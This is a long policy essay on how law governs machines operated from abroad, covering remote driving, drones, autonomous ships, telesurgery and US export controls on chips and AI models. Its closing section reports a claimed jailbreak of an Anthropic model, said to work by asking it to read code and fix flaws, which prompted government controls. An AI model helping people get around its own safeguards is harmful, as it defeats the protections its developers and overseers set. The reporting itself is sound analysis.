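The Law Commission's reasons for banning remote driving from abroad also apply to remote assistance from abroad, which the ban would not cover. If inspectors cannot check rest breaks at a foreign driving centre, they cannot check them at a foreign assistance centre either.

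The location rule seems justified for people who drive in traffic. A driver who is drunk for ten minutes can kill someone, and no licence condition lets the local police find out in time. The rule is harder to justify for assistants, because the car has to avoid collisions without them. A licence backed by local assets and a right to audit would deal with most of the danger from assistants at a lower cost.

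Better evidence should come from Germany. The keeper of each approved vehicle must commission independent research on its safety, the effects on the drivers and whether the regulation's requirements make sense. The final reports are due 36 months after a vehicle's registration, so the first cannot be due before about December 2028, several months after California's rule begins.

### Do these rules reach a model hosted abroad?

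All three location rules cover human drivers. The Law Commission defines a driver as an individual, and the German regulation defines remote driving as something a natural person does. California requires remote drivers to hold driving licences, which a model cannot hold. If a model in Virginia drove a car through Hamburg with no human at the controls, the German location rule would not apply to it. The car's keeper would have to seek approval under Germany's separate provisions for automated and autonomous driving, which the regulation does not change.

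The other two rules would not apply to the model either. California already requires manufacturers to get approval before their autonomous vehicles use public roads, and the Law Commission wanted a licensed operator to oversee every vehicle that travels without a driver or a responsible person inside. In both places, a regulator could ask where the software runs before giving permission, but the rule about the driver's location adds nothing to that approval process.

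The German wording comes closest to covering a server. The equipment that must be in Germany includes the control station, which the regulation defines as all the components and systems outside the vehicle that enable a person to drive it. If a driver in Hamburg steers a van using video that a server in Virginia has sharpened and labelled, the server is arguably part of the control station and would have to move to Germany. If the company then replaced the driver with a model running on that server, the regulation would no longer require the server to be in Germany, because no person would be driving.

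## How drones and ships are regulated across borders

Aircraft and ships have long crossed borders, so treaties settle which government is responsible for what. In 2026, new international rules took effect for large aircraft and cargo ships whose pilot or captain may be in another country. No treaty covers the Hamburg robot in this way, but these rules are the best available guide to what such a treaty could contain.

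### Five countries and one cargo drone

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, oversees the basic treaty for aviation, the Chicago Convention of 1944. Under Article 8, an aircraft may fly without a pilot on board over a member country only with that country's special permission. The article applies whether a person on the ground or a computer flies the aircraft.

ICAO has since added rules that let governments rely on one another's checks. It lists three requirements for international flights by remotely piloted aircraft: a licence for the pilot, an airworthiness certificate for the aircraft, and a certificate for the operator, the company that runs the flights. The operator certificate comes from Annex 6 to the convention, in Part IV, which has applied since 26 November 2026. Countries put such annexes into their own law. For example, the Civil Aviation Authority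 of Fiji's *Operation of Aircraft Part IV* (2025) appears to reproduce the international text.

Suppose a Canadian company flies a large cargo drone, registered in Ireland, from Fiji to Tonga, while the pilot sits at a control station in the Philippines. The five governments would divide the work as follows:

| Country | Connection to the flight | What its government does |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | The operator's main office | Issues the operator certificate, issues or validates the pilot's licence, and oversees the data link to the aircraft |
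| Ireland | The aircraft's registration | Issues or validates the airworthiness certificate |
| Philippines | The control station | Applies its own laws to the station and can inspect contractors there |
| Fiji | Take-off | Authorises the flight |
| Tonga | Overflight and landing | Authorises the flight over its territory and monitors the foreign operator |

Tonga has to accept the Canadian operator certificate if Canada's requirements are at least as strict as the international standards. Tonga then doesn't have to examine the company's training and maintenance again, but it can still refuse the flight under Article 8. If Tonga suspects the company of breaking Tongan rules, it must notify the company immediately and, if the matter is serious, Canada too.

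National rules still vary somewhat, so an operator has to check each country's rules before a flight. A government that cannot comply with an ICAO standard must tell the organisation how its own rules differ.

### Control stations abroad and handovers

Under Part IV, the operator of a remotely piloted aircraft must check the providers of safety-critical services, which include control stations "located anywhere in the world". The operator must also make sure that everyone involved knows they have to obey the laws of both the country where the aircraft flies and the country where the station is. Germany, by contrast, does not allow foreign control stations for remotely driven cars.

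If a contractor runs the station, the operator's home country shares supervision with the country where the contractor has its main office, which may not be where the station is. If the Philippine station belonged to a Singaporean firm, Canada and Singapore would share supervision. The Philippines could still inspect the station, because the operator must ensure that local authorities can inspect its contractors' premises, equipment and documents.

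Several governments have agreed in advance who inspects the control station, and each has some reason to trust the others' work. The Law Commission wanted roughly this kind of arrangement before Britain allowed anyone to drive a car on its roads from abroad.

Under the rules for handing over an aircraft from one station to another, the pilot giving up control stays responsible until the pilot at the other station confirms that they have it. The first station must be able to take the aircraft back if the handover fails. Only one station may control the aircraft at any time, and the same operator must control all the stations involved. After an accident, an investigator should therefore be able to establish who was flying at a given second, and from which country. No comparable international rule covers Waymo's transfers of work between its centres in different countries.

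Each aircraft also has one remote pilot-in-command, who is responsible for its safety from when it is ready to move until it has come to rest and its engine is off. That pilot may control only one aircraft at a time. During a long flight, the role can pass from one pilot to another.

### Drones outside the system

Part IV covers only the "certified" category, which is for drones risky enough that governments regulate them like conventional aircraft. It does not cover the "open" (low-risk) and "specific" (medium-risk) categories. Drones in those two categories may still fly across borders, or fly in one country with the pilot in another, but they must follow the national rules of every country involved.

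The pilot of a low-risk drone will rarely be in a different country from the drone, because flights in that category normally have to stay within the pilot's sight. The EU's drone regulation (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2025) defines this as continuous, unaided visual contact that lets the pilot steer the drone clear of people, obstacles and other aircraft. A pilot could do that from another country only near a border.

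Part IV's definitions also leave out aircraft with no human pilot, a gap that matters more for cloud-hosted AI. They define a remote pilot as a person, and a remotely piloted aircraft as one that somebody pilots from a control station. If a model in Virginia flew a cargo drone with no human pilot, the drone would still need Article 8 permission from every country on its route, but other countries would probably have no duty to accept an American certificate for it. Each could set its own conditions or refuse.

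### A ship's captain on shore

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for cargo ships that operate autonomously or under remote control. Governments have been able to apply it voluntarily since 1 July. The IMO plans to adopt a binding version by July 2030, which would take effect on 1 January 2032 (IMO, 2026).

The code's text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), defines a remote operations centre as a place away from the ship from which some or all of the ship's functions can be operated. The ship should carry a safety certificate that lists its approved centres, and each centre should have a separate certificate for every ship it operates. "The Administration" issues these certificates. In SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, that term means the government of the flag state,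 where the ship is registered. The flag state may authorise an organisation it recognises to issue them instead.

If a centre in Manila operated one Norwegian ship and one Liberian ship, Norway and Liberia would each certify the centre. Both would also have to approve the plan for sharing watches and other tasks among the centre's staff. If the Norwegian ship changed flag, its certificates would lapse and the new flag state would have to satisfy itself that the ship complied.

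The code's provisions on certificates and remote operations have no special rule for a centre outside the flag state. A centre should be in a "suitable location", and its certificate has a space for the address. Norway would therefore certify the Manila centre just as it would one in Oslo. If the centre performed badly, Norway could withdraw its certificate, and would then have to review the ship's certificate. However, Norwegian officials could not enter the Manila office without permission from the Philippines, and these provisions give the Philippines no part in supervising it. The aviation rules are better here, since they provide for inspections by the authorities of the country where a contractor works.

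Every ship should have a human master, or captain, who is responsible for it at all times, however much of the work is automated. The master may work from a remote operations centre unless there are people on the ship, in which case the master should be on board. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one can be responsible at a time. A master needs enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking over. The ship and the centre should both show clearly which location has control, and two locations should never be able to control the ship at once.

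The code allows either a human or software to perform control actions, so the master does not have to steer. An AI model may navigate as long as the people in charge can understand what it is doing and override it. The code keeps a person responsible even when a model makes the decisions, which the aviation rules do not yet do for fully automated aircraft.

The code is less clear about a model running in a data centre. Read literally, it would require a data centre that steers a ship to be certified as a remote operations centre, because the ship's functions can be operated from there. But a remote operations centre must have qualified staff and control stations where they can keep watch. A data centre could hardly meet these requirements unless the flag state treated it as equipment belonging to a staffed centre elsewhere.

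Governments also have not settled how much control a coastal state has over autonomous ships in its waters. During the committee's discussion, one government repeated that it had the right to regulate the entry of these ships into its waters, according to IMO. Another concern was whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue the provisional certificates that a ship needs for testing. The adopted text assigns this to "the Administration", which appears to mean the flag state, even though the tests may take place off another country's coast. As long as the code is voluntary, a coastal state has no duty under it to accept the flag state's certificate.

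### The country that only hosts the relay

A control signal may also pass through a country that has neither the pilot nor the machine. On 15 July 2025, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on such a case, in which two Yemeni men whose relatives had died in a 2012 US drone strike in Yemen argued that Germany was partly responsible. *Top German Court Allows US Air Base Facility to Support Drone Attacks* (2025) reports that a satellite relay station at the US air base in Ramstein, in western Germany, had facilitated the strikes. heise online's *Ramstein landmark ruling* describes the drone as reportedly controlled from Ramstein, but the claim against Germany rested on the relay.

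According to *No responsibility, no consequences*, a statement by the human rights organisation ECCHR, the United States could not control its drones over Yemen in real time without the data relayed through Ramstein.

The family sued the German government in 2014. In 2019 an appeal court in Münster found "factual indications" that past strikes had been unlawful (German Practice in International Law, *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use*, 2021). It ordered the government to take appropriate measures to ensure that the United States complied with international law when using Ramstein for strikes in Yemen. The Federal Administrative Court overturned that order in 2020 because it considered the government's diplomatic efforts sufficient.

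The Constitutional Court also ruled against the two men, but it held that Germany has a general mandate to protect fundamental human rights abroad. This mandate becomes a concrete duty only in certain cases. One condition is a "sufficient connection" to the German state, according to the Associated Press' *Top German court rejects case over U.S. drone strikes in Yemen* (2025). Another is a serious risk of systematic violations of international law. osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* reports that the court found no such risk in the lower courts' findings and therefore left open whether Germany was responsible for the drone operations. By that account, the judgment does not settle whether hosting a relay is a sufficient connection.

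DW's *US drone war* (2025) reported that the outcome left Berlin "not absolved of all responsibility", while ECCHR's headline said the opposite. Berlin does retain some responsibility in principle, as DW reported, but ECCHR is right that the two men won nothing.

This reasoning poses little legal risk to a country whose cables carry traffic between Hamburg and Virginia, because one accidental injury in a supermarket is far from a systematic violation of international law. The judgment also concerns the German state's duties under its own constitution, so it does not bind other countries or decide whether a company that runs a relay must pay damages. A data centre is more closely connected to the harm than a relay is, because the model inside it makes the decisions, but the court had no reason to consider that situation.

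### Would it help to give the robot a nationality?

Aircraft and ships have three things that most robots lack: a registered nationality, one named person in charge, and certificates that other countries recognise.

| | Large remotely piloted aircraft | Autonomous cargo ship | Hamburg robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Country of registration | Flag state | None |
| Person in charge | Remote pilot-in-command | Master | Nobody for the whole control chain |
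| Approval of remote control | Operator certificate | A certificate for each centre and ship | None |
| Recognition abroad | Required if the issuing country meets ICAO standards | Voluntary for now | The maker's declaration counts across the EU, but covers only the robot |

Registering the robot would give a German inspector little new power, because the inspector can already have it seized. Giving the robot a nationality would help only if that obliged some government to supervise the model in Virginia and the worker in Manila as well as the robot.

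Aviation has already shifted some of this work away from the country of registration. Since November 2022, the operator's home country has been responsible for licensing remote pilots. The same approach would suit robots better than assigning them a flag. An American authority could certify the company that runs the model after checking its software updates, its records and its contractor in Manila. Germany would agree to accept the certificate if the American checks met a common standard. After the accident in March, the German inspector could then have called an American authority with the power to demand answers from the company.

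One objection is that companies might move to whichever country has the weakest checks, much as shipowners can choose a flag. The aviation rules reduce that risk by tying the operator certificate to the company's principal place of business and by letting other countries reject certificates that fall below the international standard. A bigger obstacle is that shop robots have no such standard, and no equivalent of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to set one. The United States also has little reason to build an inspection service that would mainly benefit shoppers in other countries.

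The idea of one person in charge is harder to apply to robots. If each of Telexistence's shop robots in Japan needed its own pilot, as a large drone does, the company would need more than 300 people on duty at once, and the robots would probably no longer be worth having. A person made responsible for 50 robots could not watch them all and would mainly be somebody to blame. It would make more sense to name a manager with the authority to suspend the whole service.

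Aircraft are also a poor comparison because they physically cross the border. Tonga can see a cargo drone coming and refuse to let it land. The Hamburg robot never leaves the supermarket, and its commands arrive over an ordinary internet connection that no border official checks. Germany could require permission for foreign control of shop robots, but it would have to search individual shops to find them.

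Cost is another difference. Certifying every operator and control centre is affordable for cargo aircraft and ships, which are expensive and can kill many people at once. A shop robot is closer in price and public danger to a small drone, which ICAO has left to the national rules of each country involved.

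## How remote surgery and telemedicine are regulated across borders

In September 2001, surgeons in New York used a remotely controlled robot to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. Twenty-five years later, governments still have no treaty for remote surgery like those for aircraft and ships. They rely mainly on licensing doctors, and they disagree about which country's licence a doctor needs when the patient is in another country.

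### How a long-distance operation works

The surgeon sits at a console with a three-dimensional view from a camera inside the patient's body. The console turns the surgeon's hand movements into signals, a network carries the signals to the robot, and the robot's arms repeat the movements. A local team looks after the patient and assists the robot. In a well-run operation, another surgeon in the room with the patient has a second console and can take over.

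Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) write in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* that the 2001 operation was driven more by technical novelty than by clinical rigour. Research then moved slowly for about 20 years, perhaps because the robots were limited and the connections unstable. In January 2025, Ferreira, Sugai and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology* that it was still unclear, for lack of data, whether telesurgery was feasible.

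The trial by Wang and colleagues is the first to randomly assign patients to remote or local surgery. Five Chinese hospitals enrolled 72 people who needed surgery for prostate cancer or a kidney tumour. Nine withdrew, mostly to have surgery with a better-known robot, which left 32 remote operations and 31 local ones. The remote surgeons were 1,000 to 2,800 km from their patients, and the average round-trip signal delay was 20 to 48 milliseconds.

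All 32 remote operations met the trial's definition of success, which was that no local surgeon had to take over. The one failure was in the local group, where the hospital postponed an operation because equipment had crushed a cable. One patient in the remote group had a heart attack, which the researchers did not link directly to the surgery. They reported no other serious complications in either group.

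These are good results from a small trial. There were no takeovers in 32 operations, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 11. The medical teams judged their own success, although they used criteria set in advance, and employees of the robot's manufacturer co-wrote the paper. Every surgeon had already performed more than 500 robotic operations. The hospitals used dedicated lines with a backup, so a hospital with an ordinary internet connection could not count on the same results.

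The surgeon and patient were both in China for every operation in the trial, so the trial raised no question about whose law applied. In March, The London Clinic (2026) announced that a surgeon in London had operated on a patient 2,400 km away in Gibraltar. That operation does raise the question, because Gibraltar, a British overseas territory, has its own laws and courts.

### Where does remote treatment take place?

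Most US states treat medical care as happening where the patient is, so a doctor in New York who treats a patient in Texas by video generally needs a Texas licence. For care between European Union member states, Article 3(d) of the EU's 2011 directive on patients' rights instead treats telemedicine as happening where the provider is established. A doctor in Lyon who treats a patient in Hamburg by video therefore works under French rules.

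| | Patient-location rule | Provider-location rule |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | Most US states | The EU, between member states |
| Licence the doctor needs | The patient's state | The provider's country |
| Rules the doctor must learn | Those of every state with patients | One set |
| Main difficulty for the patient | The local regulator may be unable to reach the doctor | The regulator in charge is abroad |

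Other countries also apply some of their own laws to foreign providers. Australia's privacy and consumer laws, for example, cover overseas companies that offer telehealth to Australian residents, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Cross-border healthcare provided via telemedicine*.

The EU's Court of Justice examined the provider-location rule in case C-115/24, which concerned dental aligners, a kind of removable brace. According to unyer, an alliance of law firms, a dentist in Austria saw patients in person and scanned their teeth, and companies based in Germany then provided the aligner treatment remotely. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Austrian Dental Chamber wanted a court to stop the dentist from working with the German company because the company had no Austrian licence. Austria's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the EU rules.

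On 11 September 2025 the Court held that the law of the provider's country governs telemedicine. *Cross-border telemedicine*, a commentary on the judgment, explains that the Court distinguished purely remote care from "hybrid" care, which is partly hands-on. The rule covers only the remote part. The German company could follow German rules for its online work, but the dentist's examinations in Austria remained subject to Austrian rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) cautions that national restrictions, including Germany's, still tightly limit what telemedicine companies can do.

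It is less clear how the judgment applies to surgery. If a surgeon in Lyon operates on a patient in Hamburg, the surgeon works entirely through a network, which points to French rules. But a team in the room must also give the anaesthetic, handle the instruments and stand by. French rules could apply to the surgeon and German rules to the local team, though the two countries' standards might differ, which would be awkward if the patient were injured during a handover between the remote surgeon and a local one.

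The contract may also matter. If the Hamburg hospital hires the surgeon as part of its own service, the provider is arguably the hospital, which is in the same country as the patient. The EU rule does not cover providers outside the EU, so France could still insist on its own licensing rules if the New York surgeons repeated their 2001 operation today.

### Consent, licences and insurance

Suppose a surgeon in New York operates on a patient in a Hamburg hospital. The patient has to consent, and needs to know who will control the robot, from which country, and what will happen if the connection fails. An anaesthetised patient can't agree to a change of surgeon, so the consent should cover the standby surgeon too. The Hamburg hospital is well placed to obtain consent because its staff can answer questions in person. The remote surgeon should also speak to the patient, as the surgeons in the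 Chinese trial did in a remote consultation before each operation.

The standby surgeon needs a German licence in any case. The New York surgeon probably needs German permission as well, since the EU's provider-location rule doesn't apply. A surgeon in Lyon could argue that a French licence is enough, at least for the remote part of the work.

Health insurance pays for the operation, and the surgeon's or hospital's liability insurance pays if a mistake injures the patient. Within the EU, the patient's own health system reimburses cross-border care that it would have covered at home, normally up to what it would have paid there. The 2011 directive also requires each country to have a system of liability insurance, or something equivalent, for treatment on its territory, which for telemedicine means the provider's country.

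Outside the EU, insurance cover depends largely on the wording of the policies. A New York surgeon's policy might exclude patients abroad or work done without a local licence, so the Hamburg hospital should get the insurer's written agreement before the operation. It should also record who had control at each moment. Otherwise, each surgeon's insurer could claim that the other surgeon was operating when the injury happened.

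### Texas, New York and one prescription

The two rules can give opposite answers about the same act. Texas accused Margaret Carpenter, a doctor in New York, of prescribing abortion medication by telemedicine to a woman in the Dallas area. She offered no defence, so in February 2025 a Texas court issued a default judgment against her. It held that she had practised medicine in Texas without a licence and broken the state's abortion law. The court ordered her to pay $100,000 and stop prescribing such drugs to Texans, according to Clearinghouse's *Texas v. Bruck*, a summary of the litigation that followed.

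Texas then tried to enforce the judgment in New York, where a "shield law" prevents public employees from helping other states penalise health care that New York protects. Taylor Bruck, the acting clerk of Ulster County, twice refused to file the judgment. Texas sued him and lost in October 2025. Judge David Gandin wrote that the services Carpenter provided "are legal in New York State", as quoted in JURIST's *Judge dismisses Texas bid to enforce abortion judgment against New York doctor*.

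Gandin decided that the clerk had followed New York law, and found that nobody had properly raised a constitutional challenge to that law in the case. He did not decide which state's law ought to govern the prescription. Texas appealed, as did New York's attorney general, whom the judge had not allowed to join the case. Both appeals were still pending in April 2026. New York's shield law protects only certain kinds of care, and the state has not adopted a provider-location rule for all of medicine.

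The US Supreme Court may have to settle the wider question. In September 2026, Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama asked it to strike down the shield laws of New York, Massachusetts and California in their *Motion for Leave to File Bill of Complaint*. The three states argue that these laws override their abortion policies and violate states' constitutional duty to respect one another's judgments. Supporters of the laws answer that doctors should not be punished for care that is lawful where they practise.

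Texas may soon change its approach. In November it dropped similar suits against two doctors in California and a nurse practitioner in Delaware, and its incoming attorney general has promised not to sue out-of-state doctors who mail abortion pills, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas drops abortion pill lawsuits against out-of-state medical providers* (2026). Texas did not drop Carpenter's case.

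Texas had a strong link to the case because the patient was there, and it won in its own court, but it still could not collect the money. A German authority seeking something from the US company in Virginia would be in a weaker position than Texas, because the constitutional duty US states owe each other does not extend to foreign countries.

### Which rule suits a machine directed by AI?

A provider-location rule would be convenient for the company that runs the Hamburg robot's model, because it could offer the model everywhere while following only American law. The rule is defensible for doctors in the EU because every member state licenses its doctors and accepts the Court of Justice's interpretation of the shared rules. No American equivalent of a medical board licenses models to control shop robots, so a company bound only by its home country's rules could have very few to follow.

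Telemedicine is also different because the patient can ask where the remote doctor is licensed and refuse treatment. The Hamburg customer was only shopping and had no reason to know that anyone in Virginia was involved.

Copying the Court's treatment of hybrid care, with German law for the robot's body and American law for the model, wouldn't work well because the model's output becomes a physical movement in Hamburg. A customer standing next to the robot can't ignore its arm the way a patient can ignore bad advice given by video.

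The law of the country where the machine operates is therefore the better choice for regulating how it must behave. EU law similarly separates the doctor from the equipment. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices covers devices that a business abroad uses to diagnose or treat people in the EU over the internet, even if the doctor's professional duties come from another country's law.

The best argument for the provider-location rule is that it is easier to enforce. American authorities can inspect and punish an American company, while German authorities may end up, like Texas, with a judgment they cannot enforce. But an American regulator could act only if American law placed obligations on the company. Germany could keep its own safety rules and still rely on American inspectors if it recognised American certificates, as countries do for large drones.

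Neither licensing rule covers surgery in which a model replaces the surgeon. A model cannot hold a medical licence, so a regulator would have to name a doctor responsible for the operation or approve the model as a device. The Chinese trial does not show that surgery by a model would be safe, because people controlled all of the trial's robots. Members of the public were willing to take part in trials but said "not yet" to fully autonomous surgery, according to an editorial published with the trial and reported by BMJ Group.

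### What a qualified person beside the machine adds

The standby surgeon's console is in the operating room, so it still works if the long-distance connection fails. The surgeon can also see the patient directly and talk to the nurses. Regulators benefit too, because someone with control over the robot holds a local licence and is within reach of local inspectors, whichever country's law governs the remote surgeon.

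However, the Chinese trial gives little evidence of how well an emergency takeover works, because none was needed. Wang and colleagues present telesurgery as a way to help rural hospitals that lack specialists, but their safeguard was a local surgeon able to finish the operation, and a hospital with such a surgeon has less need of a remote one. For some operations, a less specialised surgeon who can control bleeding and keep the patient stable until help arrives might be enough, but the trial did not test this.

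A supermarket could manage with much less expertise. The person on duty would need to know how to stop the robot, free a trapped hand and call an ambulance. One trained employee could cover all the robots in a shop, so the safeguard would not cancel out the savings from automation.

That employee could not press a button fast enough to prevent every injury, so the robot would still need its force limiter. The employee's main job is to stop the robot immediately after an accident, when the model in Virginia or the worker in Manila may try to continue the task without realising that somebody is hurt. The stop button in the shop must therefore override both of them, and only someone in the shop should be able to release it.

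## When running a machine abroad needs an export or import licence

Export controls require a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreign places or people. Governments use them mainly to keep technology away from hostile armies and weapons programmes, so a licensing official cares more about who will get a machine than about whether it is safe to be near. A robot that meets every safety rule in Hamburg can therefore still need a licence from a government on another continent.

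### Four checks under American rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs the main American system. A company that wants to supply or direct a robot abroad can work through the rules in this order:

1. Is the robot itself on the Commerce Control List? The list gives sensitive products a classification number, which helps determine whether the seller needs a licence for a particular destination.
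2. Does any software or technical knowledge go abroad? Emailing a program to another country is an export. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts too, as a "deemed export".
3. Who is the customer? The government keeps lists of foreign companies and people who may not receive certain items without a licence.
4. What will the customer use it for? Some uses, such as making missiles or chemical weapons, can require a licence even if the first three checks raise no problem.

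The second check is the difficult one for cloud-hosted AI, because the supermarket uses a model that it never receives. When a company asked in 2008 whether selling computing power over the internet was an export, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that this service falls outside the export rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The Bureau's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) took the same view of customers who send data to a program on an American server and get processed data back without downloading the program. In such cases, it said, "there is no export of software".

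This position holds only if the customer cannot download the software or otherwise receive code, a licence key or controlled technology, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Neither opinion dealt with a machine, but the Hamburg robot works in much the same way. It sends pictures to Virginia and receives movement commands back. A command to raise the arm by four centimetres is not a copy of the model, and nobody could learn from it how to build one. So sending commands alone probably doesn't make the service an export. But the 2014 opinion left open whether technology might cross the border even when software does not. If the company in Virginia also sent design files or new code for the arm's controller, it would have to check separately whether those need a licence.

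Commands matter more for the fourth check. The bureau warned in 2009 that an American company needs a licence for any service that it knows will directly assist in making or using missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. A company counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that its service will be used this way. The cloud provider that asked for the 2009 opinion could not see what its customers were running, but the company in Virginia receives live video of whatever the robot is picking up, so it would find it much harder to claim it didn't know.

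### A supermarket, a sanctioned owner and a missile factory

The Hamburg robot travels from Japan to Germany without passing through the United States, so Japan's export rules are the first to check. American rules can also apply if the robot contains controlled American parts, such as an advanced chip, although they often don't apply if those parts make up a small enough share of the robot. Even a shelf-stocking robot could be controlled, because its classification depends on its technical features as well as its job. The supermarket should ask the Osaka company for the classification in writing.

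Any software the US company supplies to run on the robot is an export, and so are any engineering manuals it sends to Manila. But many exports of ordinary commercial software don't need a licence. A contractor who only watches video and moves a joystick receives little that the rules would treat as technology. It would be different if the contractor could open controlled source code, because foreign nationals' access to controlled software or technology may require a licence even when it is in the cloud, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*.

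A supermarket that sells juice should easily pass the third and fourth checks. The US company probably needs no American licence to direct the robot.

If a person under US sanctions owned the supermarket, the US company might have to stop directing the robot, even though the robot was already in Hamburg and no software was crossing the border. Arguing that using a model isn't exporting it would help little, because sanctions can cover services too. In its 2009 opinion, the bureau cautioned that cloud providers may need a licence from the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control to serve certain places or people.

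It can also be hard to tell who counts as a listed customer. In September 2025 the bureau extended several lists, including the Entity List and the Military End User List, to companies at least half owned by listed parties (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”*, 2025). It soon suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*). Anyone selling a robot in January 2027 will have to check whether the extension is in force.

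When the customer is military, the robot's task can matter as much as the buyer's name. If the robot passed parts to workers in a missile factory in a country the rules cover, the US company would probably need a licence for the service itself, because its commands would directly assist production. The assistance would be far less direct if the robot stocked the factory's canteen, but the company would still have to check the lists and the sanctions before it sent anything.

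### Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad

Under the bureau's position on cloud services, a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could still rent time on them in another country's data centre. US export controls did not forbid the data centre from selling that time.

The government had begun to close this gap before November. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January made certain chip sales to China conditional on the buyer screening remote users. In May the bureau confirmed that its chip licence requirements also apply to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in any foreign country, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

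Since 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence from anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that an overseas data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

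"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that work as one network count together, which stops a provider from staying below the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites.

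The rule also covers a data centre that takes on such a customer after its chips have arrived. A data centre that already had such a customer must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, or face future export restrictions. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

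None of this affects a model in Virginia that directs a supermarket's robot in Hamburg. But suppose a Chinese company ran the robot's model on 2,000 H100s rented in Malaysia. The data centre would need a licence, and a model that moves robot arms is not a recommendation system. If the bureau refused the licence, the robot could lose its model even though nobody in Germany had broken a rule. A smaller Chinese robot company that rented 300 of the chips would be under the threshold and could continue operating, whatever its robots did.

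So the rule keeps part of the old position on cloud services. It ties the licence to the chips, and a robot's commands still need no licence of their own. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. That rule included a special classification for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the US company moved its model from Virginia to Frankfurt, it would be exporting those weights, but that classification would no longer be a reason to require a licence.

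Parts of the rule may change, since the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal "contestable".

### How the Commerce Department withdrew two AI models

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) argues that the United States now licenses advanced AI models in practice. The clearest example came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against two models made by the AI company Anthropic.

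Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used the same underlying model. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Fable was open to the public and had safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and a more limited release. The law firm describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

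Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any other country, or to any foreign person anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited laws that allow controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why these two models needed such controls.

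The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Because Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026), it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

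| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 12 June | The public | A limited group of customers |
| From the evening of 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| From 26 June | No customers | Organisations on a government list, including their foreign employees |
| From 1 July | The public, gradually | US organisations |

Lutnick first eased the controls in a second letter, writing that safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). His department had also assessed "diversion risks" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic's own foreign staff regained access too (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). MLex reported the end of the controls on 1 July (*Anthropic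 says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). Foreign organisations did not fully regain access, since Anthropic said only that Mythos 5 could go to American ones.

An official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the government issued the order because another company had claimed it could "jailbreak" Mythos, meaning get around its safeguards, and Anthropic had declined to pause the release. Anthropic later identified the source of the claim as a report by Amazon researchers, but said the report concerned Fable. Anthropic also said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the danger was.

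Khawam points out that the legal basis is also unsettled. Lutnick demanded a licence for exporting the models, but under the 2014 opinion, software is not exported to a customer who uses it on an American server. On that reading, most of Anthropic's foreign customers were not receiving an export.

The government can reasonably answer that a hacker who can query a model gets most of its dangerous abilities without holding a copy, so the old distinction between using software and downloading it no longer matches the risk. That seems right as policy, but it is a reason to change the published rules. A confidential letter to one company leaves every other cloud provider unsure whether it can still rely on the 2014 opinion. The November rule doesn't settle this either, because it covers access to chips, not access to an American company's model.

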